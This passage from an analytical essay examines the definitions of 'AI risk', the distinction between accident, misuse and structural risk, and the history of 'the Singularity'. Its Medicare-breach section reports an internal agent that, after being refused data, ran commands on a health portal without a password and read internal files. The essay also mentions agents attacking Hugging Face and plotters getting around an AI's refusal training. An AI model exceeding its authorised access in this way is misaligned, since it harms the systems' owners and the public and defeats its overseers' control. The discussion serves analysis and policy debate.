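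Much of this resembles dropping requirements, as Sartori recommended, but researchers sometimes replace a requirement they drop. *The Most Dangerous Creep On Campus* (Haidt, 2016) quotes Haslam's observation that researchers on workplace bullying had stopped asking about intent and emphasized the victim's perception. Two employees could then hear the same remark and only one would count as bullied. This need not create borderline cases, since one could ask each employee. But a manager who heard only the remark could not tell whether either had been bullied, and would probably complain that the definition was vague.

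In Haslam's terms, the wide reading of "AI risk" extends the narrow one horizontally, and the all-harms reading also extends it vertically. Whether the meaning of "AI risk" has crept depends on which usage came first, and Dai said the broad usage did. Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that "safety" in AI has crept in both directions.

Haslam did not mean "creep" as a condemnation. Broader concepts help people recognize suffering that they used to tolerate. Interviewed for *How “trauma” became a front in the culture war* (McBain, 2022), he emphasized these benefits, which include laws against emotional abuse and coercive control. But he also thought people may become oversensitive to small harms, take severe ones less seriously, or see the world as divided into victims and villains. He told McBain that younger reviewers of the 2016 paper seemed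 to hate it because they wrongly assumed he was criticizing people who use "trauma" broadly.

Creep is also not inevitable. Haslam and colleagues discuss a meta-analysis of studies that diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the American manual of mental disorders. It found no general loosening of the criteria between 1980 and 2013, although they had loosened for some conditions, including autism. A profession can therefore keep many of its written criteria steady while people use its vocabulary more broadly.

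Kitsik argues that people fight over widening the name of a problem because it changes how a community divides its attention and money. If a university has promised to act on sexual harassment, and people begin to use that term for harassment in the street, the university comes under pressure to act on that too. This explanation has little to do with vagueness. On her account, widening a term does hardly any damage to communication, because speakers can always add a qualification. Nor does it stop them from seeing differences. Spanish uses *dedos* for both fingers and toes, but Spanish speakers can still tell them apart.

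If Kitsik is right, some of the opposition to a broad definition of "AI risk" is really about priorities. Barnett's worry that outsiders would treat every project under the heading as equally worthwhile fits this account well. Kitsik's argument about communication is weaker where speakers could add a qualification but don't bother, as roughly happened with Shah's headline.

### Switching meanings in mid-argument

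A term can mislead people even if each of its meanings is precise. For example, someone might argue that no child should work, that every person is somebody's child, and that therefore nobody should work. The argument sounds valid only because "child" changes meaning between the premises. This fallacy is called equivocation.

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named a related manoeuvre after a kind of medieval castle, in which people lived on pleasant land called the bailey and could retreat to a fortified mound called the motte. In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), he accused postmodernist writers of advancing a bold claim, retreating to a modest one when somebody objected, and then returning to the bold one. Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014), which helped to popularize the idea, uses the example "reality is socially constructed". The modest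 claim is that people see the world through the categories of their society. For example, one person calls a bluish-green shade blue and another calls it green. The bold claim is that there is no reality apart from what a society believes. According to the blog post *a motte and bailey ambiguity* (2016), Shackel thought that such moves usually work by equivocation.

The same accusation came up in an online forum in about 2017, when a writer proposed that people worried about advanced AI should talk less about "AI risk" and more about "AI accidents". The writer defined an AI accident as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by the poor design of an AI system, and set no upper limit on the damage. The examples ranged from a self-driving car that crashes, or a household robot that cooks the cat when told to cook something for dinner, to a superintelligent machine that pursues a badly chosen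 goal. The writer hoped that sceptics would see that they already agreed with part of the concern, and that newcomers would stop imagining malicious robots.

One commenter replied that this would lead to a motte-and-bailey, in which people defend a contested claim by retreating to one that is easier to defend. People could retreat to the broad idea of preventing accidents, which hardly anyone opposes, when defending the particular account of long-term danger put forward by Bostrom and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies superhuman AI. The commenter said they would get "fewer funny looks", but only because they had muddled the two ideas.

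The commenter had a point, although the proposal presented the whole scale openly and did not require agreement on how likely the worst accidents were. Its weakness is that it relied on small, believable steps, like those in the sorites paradox, to lead newcomers from the robot and the cat to the idea of a dangerous superintelligence. Each accident on the scale may be only slightly worse than the one before, but evidence that robots misunderstand instructions is not evidence that a machine could overpower humanity, so that claim needs its own argument.

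"AI accidents" leaves out terrorists and arms races, so it is narrow enough about causes to satisfy Barnett. But it covers a wide range of severity, which was enough to make a motte-and-bailey possible. The wide reading of "AI risk" allows a different switch, in which someone defends the claim that terrorists might misuse AI and then proceeds as if they had shown that AI will escape human control. In both cases, listeners can prevent the switch by asking which claim the speaker is defending.

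### When widening adds vagueness

Broadening a term does not make it vaguer if people openly drop a requirement and can clearly tell whether new cases meet the remaining ones. For example, "any AI incident that kills 1,000 people" is clear whether the cause was a software fault or a terrorist, because deaths are counted the same way. Broadening can even make a term more precise if the dropped requirement was vague, or if the new definition covers two categories whose boundary was disputed.

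Broadening a term makes it vaguer if people keep the old definition and blur it to let new cases in, as Sartori warned. It can also do so if they replace a definite requirement with a less definite one, or if many of the new cases are borderline under a requirement that nobody previously had to examine. For example, some wars are borderline cases of "caused by AI". Whether the new cases are borderline matters more than how many there are.

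A term becomes ambiguous, rather than vague, as soon as some speakers adopt a wider meaning while others keep the old one, even if both meanings are precise. It stays ambiguous until one usage dies out or speakers routinely say which meaning they intend.

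## Can technical accidents be separated from misuse, social causes and philosophical mistakes?

On the narrow reading, "AI risk" covers only unintended technical failures. Anyone who uses the term this way has to distinguish these failures from the rest, and Dai doubted that this was worth attempting. Part of the difficulty is disagreement about what "accident" means, which a better definition can mostly resolve. It is harder to separate technical mistakes from philosophical ones.

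### Accident, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk to the older categories of accident and misuse, and distinguished the three by what someone would have to change to prevent the harm. Preventing misuse means changing a malicious person's motives or keeping the technology out of their hands, while preventing an accident takes a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. A change in one party's behaviour could greatly reduce either of these dangers, but it would make little difference to a structural risk. For example, if a careful company drops out of a race, a less careful one can take its place.

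Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structure a "perspective", not a third category separate from accidents and misuse, and they use it to explain an accident that had structural causes. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car hit and killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an overly sensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

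*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* concludes that it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural, because one can examine any risk from a structural perspective. The post suggests asking instead how much bad incentives contribute to a particular risk, or how much changing those incentives could reduce it. It allows that people could still define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, but warns that the category's boundaries would be vague.

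### Krueger's objection

In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, the machine learning researcher David Krueger (2023) argued that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change". He recommended Whittlestone's post as a primer, even though it rejects claims about proportions. But his main point, that bad incentives play a large part in most of the ways AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe, doesn't depend on such a claim.

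Krueger expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless governments regulate them, because other people would bear much of the harm. He thinks calling a resulting disaster an accident makes it sound unforeseeable and excuses developers who should have known better. He also thinks it is wrong to call it misuse, because that suggests someone intended the disaster, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. In his view, most people are just somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of catastrophe in return for a large personal benefit. He objects mainly to the assumption that every case must be either an accident or misuse.

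Many people replied that "accident" need only mean "a result that was not deliberately selected for". Krueger added this reply to his post. He agreed that people can use the word that way, but said they usually mean something stricter.

There is evidence on both sides. Arnold and Toner (2021) warn in *AI Accidents*, a policy brief, that even the most advanced AI tools can "unpredictably fail", which is close to the connotation Krueger dislikes. But they also expect the costs of such accidents to grow, so they think people can foresee that failures will happen, though not each one. In the comments on Krueger's post, Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To Shah, "structural" was the word that sounded as if no particular person or organization had done wrong. Another commenter mentioned the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island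 nuclear plant. President Carter put the word "accident" in the name of the commission that investigated it, and the commission assigned plenty of blame. But a third commenter said that road safety specialists are abandoning "accident" because it sounds like an excuse.

A comment under Whittlestone's post helps to explain the disagreement. It lists five legal categories, which differ in what a person wanted and knew:

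| Category | The person's state of mind |
|---|---|
| Intent | Wanted the harm |
| Oblique intent | Knew the harm would be a side effect |
| Recklessness | Knew the harm might be a side effect |
| Negligence | Should have known that it might |
| Accident | Had no way of knowing |

Krueger uses "accident" roughly as this list does, only for the last category. Some of his critics use it for every category except the first. Krueger expects an AI catastrophe to come from recklessness or negligence, so he and his critics could agree on all the facts of a disaster and still disagree about whether to call it an accident.

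The critics' definition would also be too broad for Barnett's purposes. If "accident" means any result that nobody chose, then many structural disasters are accidents. The First World War arguably is too, on the account Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite, in which railways helped cause it. Only the word "technical" would then exclude social causes from the narrow reading.

One commenter in the same discussion proposed a better definition, which counts a bad outcome as an accident whenever it happens because an AI system does things its designers never wanted, however reckless they were. This is almost the same as the narrow reading, and one can apply it without deciding who is to blame. It also leaves out some outcomes that nobody chose. For example, if two countries fight a war with obedient AI systems and unintentionally wipe out humanity, no system has departed from its designers' wishes, and neither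 country need be malicious.

Krueger objected that a similar definition assumes there is such a thing as "the AGI code" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person at most tasks). That criticism is fair if the danger comes from many companies' systems interacting, because there may be no single set of designers whose wishes matter. But the definition works well enough for a single system. The commenter also wanted some such distinction for a practical reason, which was that newcomers often assume people worried about extinction from AI must be talking about someone who wants to kill everyone, and keep assuming it after many corrections.

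### Technical and philosophical failure

In a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky instead divided the ways well-meaning people might fail to build a beneficial AI into technical and philosophical failures. In his terms, a failure is technical if the AI does not work the way its makers think it does. It is philosophical if they try to build the wrong thing, so that humanity would not benefit even if they succeeded.

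To illustrate technical failure, he retold a possibly apocryphal story about researchers who trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It did well in their tests but failed in use. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. His main example of philosophical failure was programmers who build an AI to implement communism. He warned that the two kinds of failure are hard to separate, since people often need technical understanding to work out what they want.

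The communism example shows why. The programmers' decision combines a factual belief, that communism will make people happy, with a value judgement, that it is good for people to be happy. They could instead give the AI only the value judgement and let it work out which political system makes people happiest. If the AI learned that communism makes people miserable, it would abandon communism. The programmers would have prevented a philosophical failure by changing the AI's design, without understanding politics any better. But if their value judgement is itself mistaken, for example because happiness is not all that matters, the AI will still pursue the wrong goal.

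Another of Yudkowsky's examples is harder to classify. In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that machines could learn to recognize human happiness from signs such as facial expressions, and that designers could then make this happiness the machines' basic goal. Yudkowsky presented this as a technical failure, because a network trained on smiling faces might also respond to tiny pictures of smiley faces, and a sufficiently powerful AI might then fill the galaxy with them. Hibbard responded to a draft of the chapter in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006). He said that networks can learn to tell a smiley from a human face, and that it is contradictory to imagine an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to see the difference.

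Hibbard's second point is weak, because an AI could understand the difference and still have the cruder network's output as its goal. But even if the network recognized human smiles perfectly, as he claims, the AI could still operate on everyone's face to fix it in a smile. The network would be working exactly as its designers expected, and their mistake would be treating smiling as the same thing as being happy. That is a philosophical failure by Yudkowsky's own definition. So a small change to the example moves it from one category to the other, although the proposal and the kind of disaster stay much the same. Hibbard and Yudkowsky's online debate soon led to an exchange about how to define happiness.

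### Dai's two questions

Dai asked Barnett whether updateless decision theory is a technical advance or a philosophical one, and whether defining the right utility function for an AI that is going to run the world is a technical problem or a philosophical one. Dai didn't see why anyone should have to answer these questions.

A decision theory is a rule for choosing rationally. Updateless decision theory, which Dai proposed in 2009, tells an agent to follow the plan that looked best before it learned anything about its situation. Suppose someone who is very good at predicting people's choices tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks a player for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the player $10,000, but only if the player would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a plan to pay is worth

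½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

on average, while a plan to refuse is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed tails, though, the player who pays just loses $100. Updateless decision theory tells the player to pay anyway. Nobody disputes the arithmetic, but people do dispute whether paying is rational, and more arithmetic will not help them to agree.

Barnett answered that updateless decision theory is definitely technical, despite its philosophical background. By "technical" Barnett meant "specific, uses math, has clear meaning within the language of computer science". This reasonably describes how many researchers use the word. It covers work unrelated to machine learning, but not the debates about machine consciousness that Barnett considered a distraction.

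The definition does less well with Dai's second question. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The AI then chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Here P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the AI takes action *a*, and U(*o*) is the utility of that outcome. Suppose the designers define U as the total amount of a certain pattern of brain activity that goes with pleasure. This definition is mathematical and specific enough for a computer scientist to understand. If the AI then replaces humanity with vats of contented brain tissue, it has maximized the function as the designers asked, but they were wrong about what is valuable.

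Barnett's definition concerns how people express an idea. But designers usually have to express a philosophical mistake in specific, mathematical terms before they can program an AI to act on it. So if we apply the definition strictly, many philosophical failures count as technical, including ones Barnett wanted to exclude.

Barnett could instead ask what knowledge would have prevented the disaster. Better computer science would have prevented the tank detector's failure, and better moral philosophy would have prevented the vats. This test comes closer to Yudkowsky's distinction and gives sensible answers in clear cases. It doesn't settle Dai's first question, because giving an AI a good decision theory requires both mathematics and a judgment about which choices are rational. Barnett's original definition still helps a student choosing a research project judge whether a problem is specific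 and mathematical enough to work on, but it is much less useful for classifying catastrophes.

### Five hard cases

The cases below test whether technical accidents can be separated from misuse, social causes and philosophical mistakes. The second column uses the improved definition of an accident, in which an AI system does something its makers did not want.

| Case | Did the AI depart from its makers' wishes? | Other causes | What the case shows |
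|---|---|---|---|
| An AI's bad moral argument persuades people, who then order atrocities | Possibly | Misuse and philosophical failure | A single disaster may need several kinds of cause |
| A laboratory cuts corners in a race and loses control of its AI | Yes | Structural | Accidents can have social causes |
| Gradual disempowerment | Not necessarily | Structural | Humanity could lose its influence without a malfunction or a villain |
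| A coup carried out with obedient AI | No, unless its makers had forbidden this | Misuse | Makers and users can want different things |
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | Yes, in its methods | Possibly negligence | People can accept the same facts and dispute the label |

Dai gave the first case as an example of the grey area between accident and misuse. If the AI's makers wanted it to give honest advice but trained it in a way that rewarded persuasive answers, the bad argument is partly a technical accident. The people who believe the argument then misuse AI by deliberately doing something terrible with it. They do this because they hold a false moral view, so the misuse is also a philosophical failure. One might prevent the atrocities by training the AI differently, limiting what people can order it to do, or teaching them to spot the flaw in the argument. It would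 be arbitrary to call the accident, the misuse or the philosophical failure the real cause.

The corner-cutting laboratory is easier to classify. If its system pursues a goal that nobody gave it, this is a technical accident under the improved definition, even though Krueger would call the managers reckless. The case resembles the Uber crash. So Barnett can't exclude every disaster with a social cause from "AI risk" without also excluding many of the loss-of-control scenarios that the narrow reading is supposed to cover.

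Jan Kulveit and colleagues, including Krueger, described the third case in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. Competition makes it hard for any one institution to hold back, and people may no longer have the money or political influence to reverse the change. Whittlestone's post discusses similar stories, in which competent people without ill intent hand control to AI because they can't otherwise remain economically or militarily competitive. It classifies these stories as neither accident nor misuse.

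This is the clearest example of a possible existential catastrophe that the narrow reading leaves out. However, the narrow reading might include one version of it. Suppose the owners of AI systems want satisfied customers, and the systems pursue high scores in customer surveys instead. Humanity could lose its influence in much the same way, but partly because the systems had goals their makers did not intend. It could be very hard to tell which version was happening.

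In the fourth case, a small group takes over a country with AI soldiers and administrators that do whatever the group tells them. This is misuse, and better control over AI would make such a takeover easier. The case becomes less clear if the company that made the AI had trained it to refuse such orders and the plotters found a way around the training. The AI would then be obeying its users while doing something its makers never wanted. A defender of the narrow reading could answer that the plotters' intentions matter more here, since they got the result they were after. One of Krueger's commenters suggested that if a would-be dictator couldn't control the AI at all, the disaster would be an accident, because it would turn out much the same whatever the dictator had wanted.

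### The Medicare breach

The last case is real. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending early on 19 June 2026. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. There it found a way to run commands on the server without a password, and it read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

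The breach is nowhere near an existential risk, so it counts as AI risk only on the all-harms reading. It is still useful for testing the line between technical accidents and other kinds of harm, because people know a good deal about what happened but disagree about what to call it. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend", which makes the breach a technical accident on the improved definition. But the agent was pursuing roughly the goal it had been given, which was to find out about medical spending, and only its methods were unintended. The narrow reading mentions unintended goals, so it needs a slight adjustment to include a case like this.

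Some Australian experts didn't accept that lack of intent was the main point. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh said OpenAI could easily have prevented the breach, for instance by disconnecting the agent's computer from the internet. Dana McKay, another academic, found it "a bit disingenuous" to call the agent misaligned, because developers program such models to overcome obstacles. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described much the same behaviour in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, saying the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer".

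The label can have practical consequences. The lawyer Blaine Hattie told Information Age that an AI agent cannot legally hold intent or knowledge, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the company had the intent or knowledge the offence requires. Hattie said this would be very difficult if the agent had acted in ways nobody foresaw. OpenAI has also handled incidents differently depending on how it classified them. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had historically treated misalignment largely as a research question, to discuss in research publications. But when its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face, it followed its usual security incident procedure.

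The Australian government has since accepted proposals that depend less on the distinction. A review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, described in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It would apply if a company's model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. A prosecutor would not have to show that anyone wanted the harm. The offence would cover many of the cases that Krueger thought the words "accident" and "misuse" leave out, although courts would still have to decide which steps are reasonable.

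### How much the fuzzy borders matter

Most useful categories have borderline cases, so these examples are a poor reason to stop distinguishing accidents from misuse. The distinction affects what people should do. If engineers make AI systems more reliably obedient, they reduce the risk that a system will pursue goals of its own, but they may also make a coup easier. Someone who treated the two dangers as one could miss this tradeoff.

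The hard cases are a stronger argument against assigning each disaster to a single category. One of Whittlestone's co-authors on the post later doubted even the modest rule that a risk is an accident if it is mostly due to incompetence, misuse if mostly due to ill intent, and structural if mostly due to incentives. It is unclear what "mostly" means when all three contribute. The co-author preferred just to remember that any of them could be involved.

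The unclear borders between these categories are a more serious problem for Barnett's original proposal, which defines AI risk narrowly. Under that definition, researchers would have to decide whether the AI with the bad moral argument is a technical or a philosophical failure before they could call it an AI risk. The broad definition includes both, so it doesn't require that decision.

Barnett could fairly answer that the central cases of technical accidents are clear and that a definition doesn't have to settle everything. That is a good defence of separating accidents from misuse, once "accident" means that an AI did something its makers did not want. It is less convincing for separating accidents from philosophical failure, because deciding what an AI should aim for is one of the main problems in building a safe AI, and it is partly technical and partly philosophical. Researchers can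 stay on the technical side by taking the makers' aims as given and studying only how to get an AI to adopt them. Someone else would then have to ask whether those aims are good, which is part of the work Dai wanted longtermists to take up.

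## What happened to the meanings of "the Singularity" and "AGI"?

Barnett cited "the Singularity" as a precedent for "AI risk" turning into a buzzword. The writers who made "the Singularity" famous meant different things by it from the beginning, but the comparison assumes that specialists once shared a narrow definition and then widened it.

### Four founding texts

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam put the word "singularity" into print in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of his friend. He recalled a conversation between them about the "ever accelerating progress of technology". This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. He devoted one sentence to this and did not mention intelligent machines. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function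 comes arbitrarily close to every value. Both men knew that, but Ulam's brief report doesn't show whether either of them meant the term technically.

The idea of machines that design better machines came from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and his argument can be made without the word "singularity".

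The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the two ideas together in *Technological Singularity* (1993), which predicted that technology would soon create minds more intelligent than human ones and that our old models of the world would then fail. AI was one of four routes he described. Computer networks might also "wake up", people might become superhumanly intelligent by working closely with computers, or biologists might improve the brain. He said he would be surprised if such minds appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

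Vinge noticed that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found several meanings in Vinge's own essay, including the arrival of superhuman minds and the point beyond which nobody can foresee the future.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil then reached a much larger audience with *The Singularity Is Near*. Its first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil, 2005), defined the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. This includes superhuman intelligence, but also longer lives and the merging of people with their technology. Kurzweil calculated that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, so progress in the twenty-first century would equal about 20,000 years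 of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

Kurzweil also credited von Neumann with observing that progress is exponential, though Ulam had written only that it was accelerating. Exponential growth is one of many kinds of accelerating growth, and most of the confusion about whether the Singularity is really a singularity comes from treating them all as the same.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which studied how to make self-improving AI safe, in 2000. In an essay for its blog, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted discussions of the Singularity into three schools, each with a fairly modest core claim and a stronger one.

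| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change | Change follows smooth curves, so we can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive | Kurzweil |
| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict what smarter minds will do, so the future after their arrival is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
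| Intelligence Explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still, which creates a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement on average, so intelligence rapidly rises far above the human level | Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky pointed out that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose someone predicts what 2099 will be like by extending Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, past the arrival of superhuman AI. Under the strong Event Horizon claim, nobody can make such a prediction, while under the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, the predicted progress is far too slow because minds running at the speed of transistors would be doing the research. These two claims also fit badly with each other, because nobody can justifiably predict an explosion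 if the future is absolutely unpredictable.

The Event Horizon school defends its strong claim with a comparison to chess. A person would have to play as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move. That seems right, but a weak player can still predict that Deep Blue will win.

Yudkowsky was annoyed when people mashed the schools together into "Singularity paste". He was more annoyed by a "dreaded fourth meaning", which he called apocalyptism. Someone reads a blog post about a newspaper article about the Singularity and learns none of the three theses, only that some crazy nerds expect an "unspecified huge nerd thing" to happen. The term has become a buzzword that keeps its associations but not its content. But in Yudkowsky's account, the content is lost as the idea passes from one reader to the next, and no researcher has to widen a definition for this to happen.

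He also complained about a definition that was too thin. An old FAQ by the Extropians, a group of technology enthusiasts, defined the Singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it slows down. That is clear enough, but it gives nobody a reason to care about that moment.

### When growth reaches infinity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, for instance by becoming infinite, as 1/*x* does when *x* is zero. Yudkowsky had once argued that computer power would do exactly this. In a message to the Extropians' mailing list, the economist Robin Hanson (1996) quoted the argument. Computer power doubles every two years. Once computers do the research, it doubles after every two years of *their* thinking time. When they are twice as fast, they fit that much thinking into one calendar year, and the doubling after that takes six months.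 The total time is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If computer power starts at 1, then after *t* years it is

P(*t*) = 4 / (4 − *t*)

which has a true singularity at *t* = 4. Mathematicians call growth of this kind hyperbolic. If every doubling instead takes two years, computer power is

P(*t*) = 2^(*t*/2)

which is ordinary exponential growth. It becomes enormous but is finite on every date.

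| Doublings completed | Computer power | Years needed if each doubling takes half as long as the last | Years needed if every doubling takes two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.996 | 20 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3.999996 | 40 |

Hanson objected that computer power is not the same as smartness. Two years later, Yudkowsky (1998) said he had meant the calculation to illustrate positive feedback and did not consider it a plausible scenario, because nothing justified assuming that the doublings would continue forever. He also thought it left out things that could speed up progress, such as nanotechnology and gains in intelligence rather than just speed.

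Sandberg discusses a more general equation that economists use for the growth of knowledge:

X′ = *g*X^φ

Here X is the amount of knowledge, X′ is how fast it is growing, and *g* is a positive constant. The exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps people produce more. Growth is exponential if φ is exactly 1, but if φ is greater than 1, knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time. The four-year example has φ = 2, but much weaker feedback has the same result. With φ = 1.1, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, infinitely many doublings fit into about 30 years.

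According to Sandberg, economists usually choose equations that rule this out because they find infinite knowledge absurd. He thought that was too hasty, because a model can describe growth well for a while even if something it leaves out will stop the growth before it becomes infinite. For the same reason, it is risky to use such a curve to make forecasts. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, recalls a famous 1960 model in which hyperbolic growth would give the world an infinite population by 2026. Growth had looked hyperbolic for much of the twentieth century, but then it slowed, and there are now a little over eight billion people.

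The curves behind Kurzweil's Singularity are exponential or "double exponential" (the exponent itself grows exponentially), and he acknowledged in the book that growth rates would remain finite. The writer Kevin Kelly therefore asked what was special about any particular date. In *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), he pointed out that an exponential curve on an ordinary chart appears to shoot upwards just before the chart ends, wherever that is. Benjamin Franklin could have drawn one in 1800 and concluded that the Singularity was about to happen. Kelly decided that the idea was meaningless.

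In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed that the Singularity was not a discrete event, but said that the metaphor referred to a black hole's event horizon, past which it is hard to see, and not to a point of infinity. He added that equal steps on a smooth curve can have unequal effects. When the early internet grew from 10,000 connected computers to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, it grew from 10 million to 20 million, which had a much larger effect even though the curve had the same shape.

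This is a fair but incomplete answer to Kelly. A steadily rising river has no special point on a graph of its height, but the moment it reaches a house matters to the people who live there. Kurzweil needed an equally definite threshold, and "irreversibly transformed" is not one. Vinge's threshold, the first mind more intelligent than any human, is better, although people could still disagree about whether a system that is superhuman at mathematics but poor at plumbing has crossed it.

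Kurzweil also compared his Singularity to an event horizon, which we cannot see past. The metaphor fits Vinge's Singularity better, because Kurzweil's book is full of predictions.

### Scholars retreat to narrower terms

By the time Sandberg surveyed definitions of "the Singularity", he could list nine. They included accelerating change, the arrival of superintelligence, a limit to prediction, a shift to a new form of social organization, and a crisis brought on by too much complexity. Some are incompatible. On one definition, progress starts to slow at the Singularity, and on another it becomes infinite (though Sandberg knew of few people, if any, who found the second plausible). Some critics wanted to abandon the term, while others dismissed the whole subject as unphysical because they assumed it involved infinity.

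Philosophers responded by choosing one meaning and stating which it was. Chalmers (2010) distinguished a loose sense, in which ever-faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, from a very strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He used the term in a moderate sense, which he considered its core, to mean Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not speed or intelligence becomes infinite.

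Others preferred the term "intelligence explosion." Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) noted that "singularity" was associated with several claims they did not want to defend, so they began by listing things they were not claiming, including that Moore's law would continue or that technological trends would be exponential. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, warned readers not to confuse the intelligence explosion with a general economic speedup, "which is now often termed a 'Singularity.'"

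The narrower term made it easier to ask a definite question. Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, where the outcome depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. For AI, *k* would be something like the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If *k* is a half, one improvement leads on average to half of another, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two. If *k* stays above 1, the process keeps growing until something stops it. Yudkowsky stressed that he wasn't arguing from the analogy and that nobody could calculate *k* for AI, but people who disagree about *k* still know what question they are disagreeing about.

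Thorstad shows that even "the Singularity" can be precise if a writer defines it. He borrows a template from Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, in which a singularity hypothesis consists of a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this will cause a discontinuity in human history. Thorstad's quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving AI systems. The hypothesis he examines is that this intelligence will grow exponentially or hyperbolically until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. That is clear enough to dispute, and he argues that nobody has given good enough evidence for such growth, partly on the grounds that good ideas tend to become harder to find.

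### The Singularity Institute sells its name

In 2008 Kurzweil and others founded Singularity University, which taught entrepreneurs and executives about fast-moving technologies. The San Francisco Bay Area then had both a Singularity Institute, which worried that AI might go catastrophically wrong, and a Singularity University, which was enthusiastic about technology in general. According to the LessWrong post *The Singularity Wars*, they had almost nothing to do with each other "except for the word".

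In December 2012 the university bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, along with the "Singularity Institute" brand. Muehlhauser, who was then running the institute, said in the press release (Singularity University, 2012) that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000. The university planned to expand the conference to cover energy, medicine, entrepreneurship and design.

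The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2013) explained that it had agreed to the change to prevent confusion with the university. Researchers it consulted about the new name said they could feel awkward working for an organization that sounded too narrow or "partisan". They also warned that an organization's activities can change, so its name should be very general. MIRI called the new name's lack of detail "a feature, not a bug".

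MIRI's change of name only partly supports Barnett's warning. The institute did give up a word whose meaning had broadened, but it chose a broader name, which *The Singularity Wars* observed would suit almost any AI research group. An organization's name serves a different function from a term in an argument, though, and MIRI could explain its purpose on its website.

The university's usage was looser than Kurzweil's own. *The Singularity Wars* reported that Yudkowsky called the university's work "technoyay". It suggested that this might be what the Singularity meant nowadays, and that it was "time to stop using the word". A commenter replied that the university would surely disagree, since it was preparing people for the accelerating change Kurzweil had described. Ten years later, *The Singularity* (Wood, 2023) found that the university was still using the word to mean roughly the disruption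 that occurs when a new technology overtakes an old one, as digital photography overtook film.

That usage confused at least some people. The pseudonymous enthusiast Singularity Utopia (2013), in *Singularity Defined and Refined*, reported often meeting people who thought the Singularity had already happened. The writer complained that if the term means only "dramatic technological change", the iPhone might qualify. The same post proposed another definition, the end of scarcity.

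### How executives use the word

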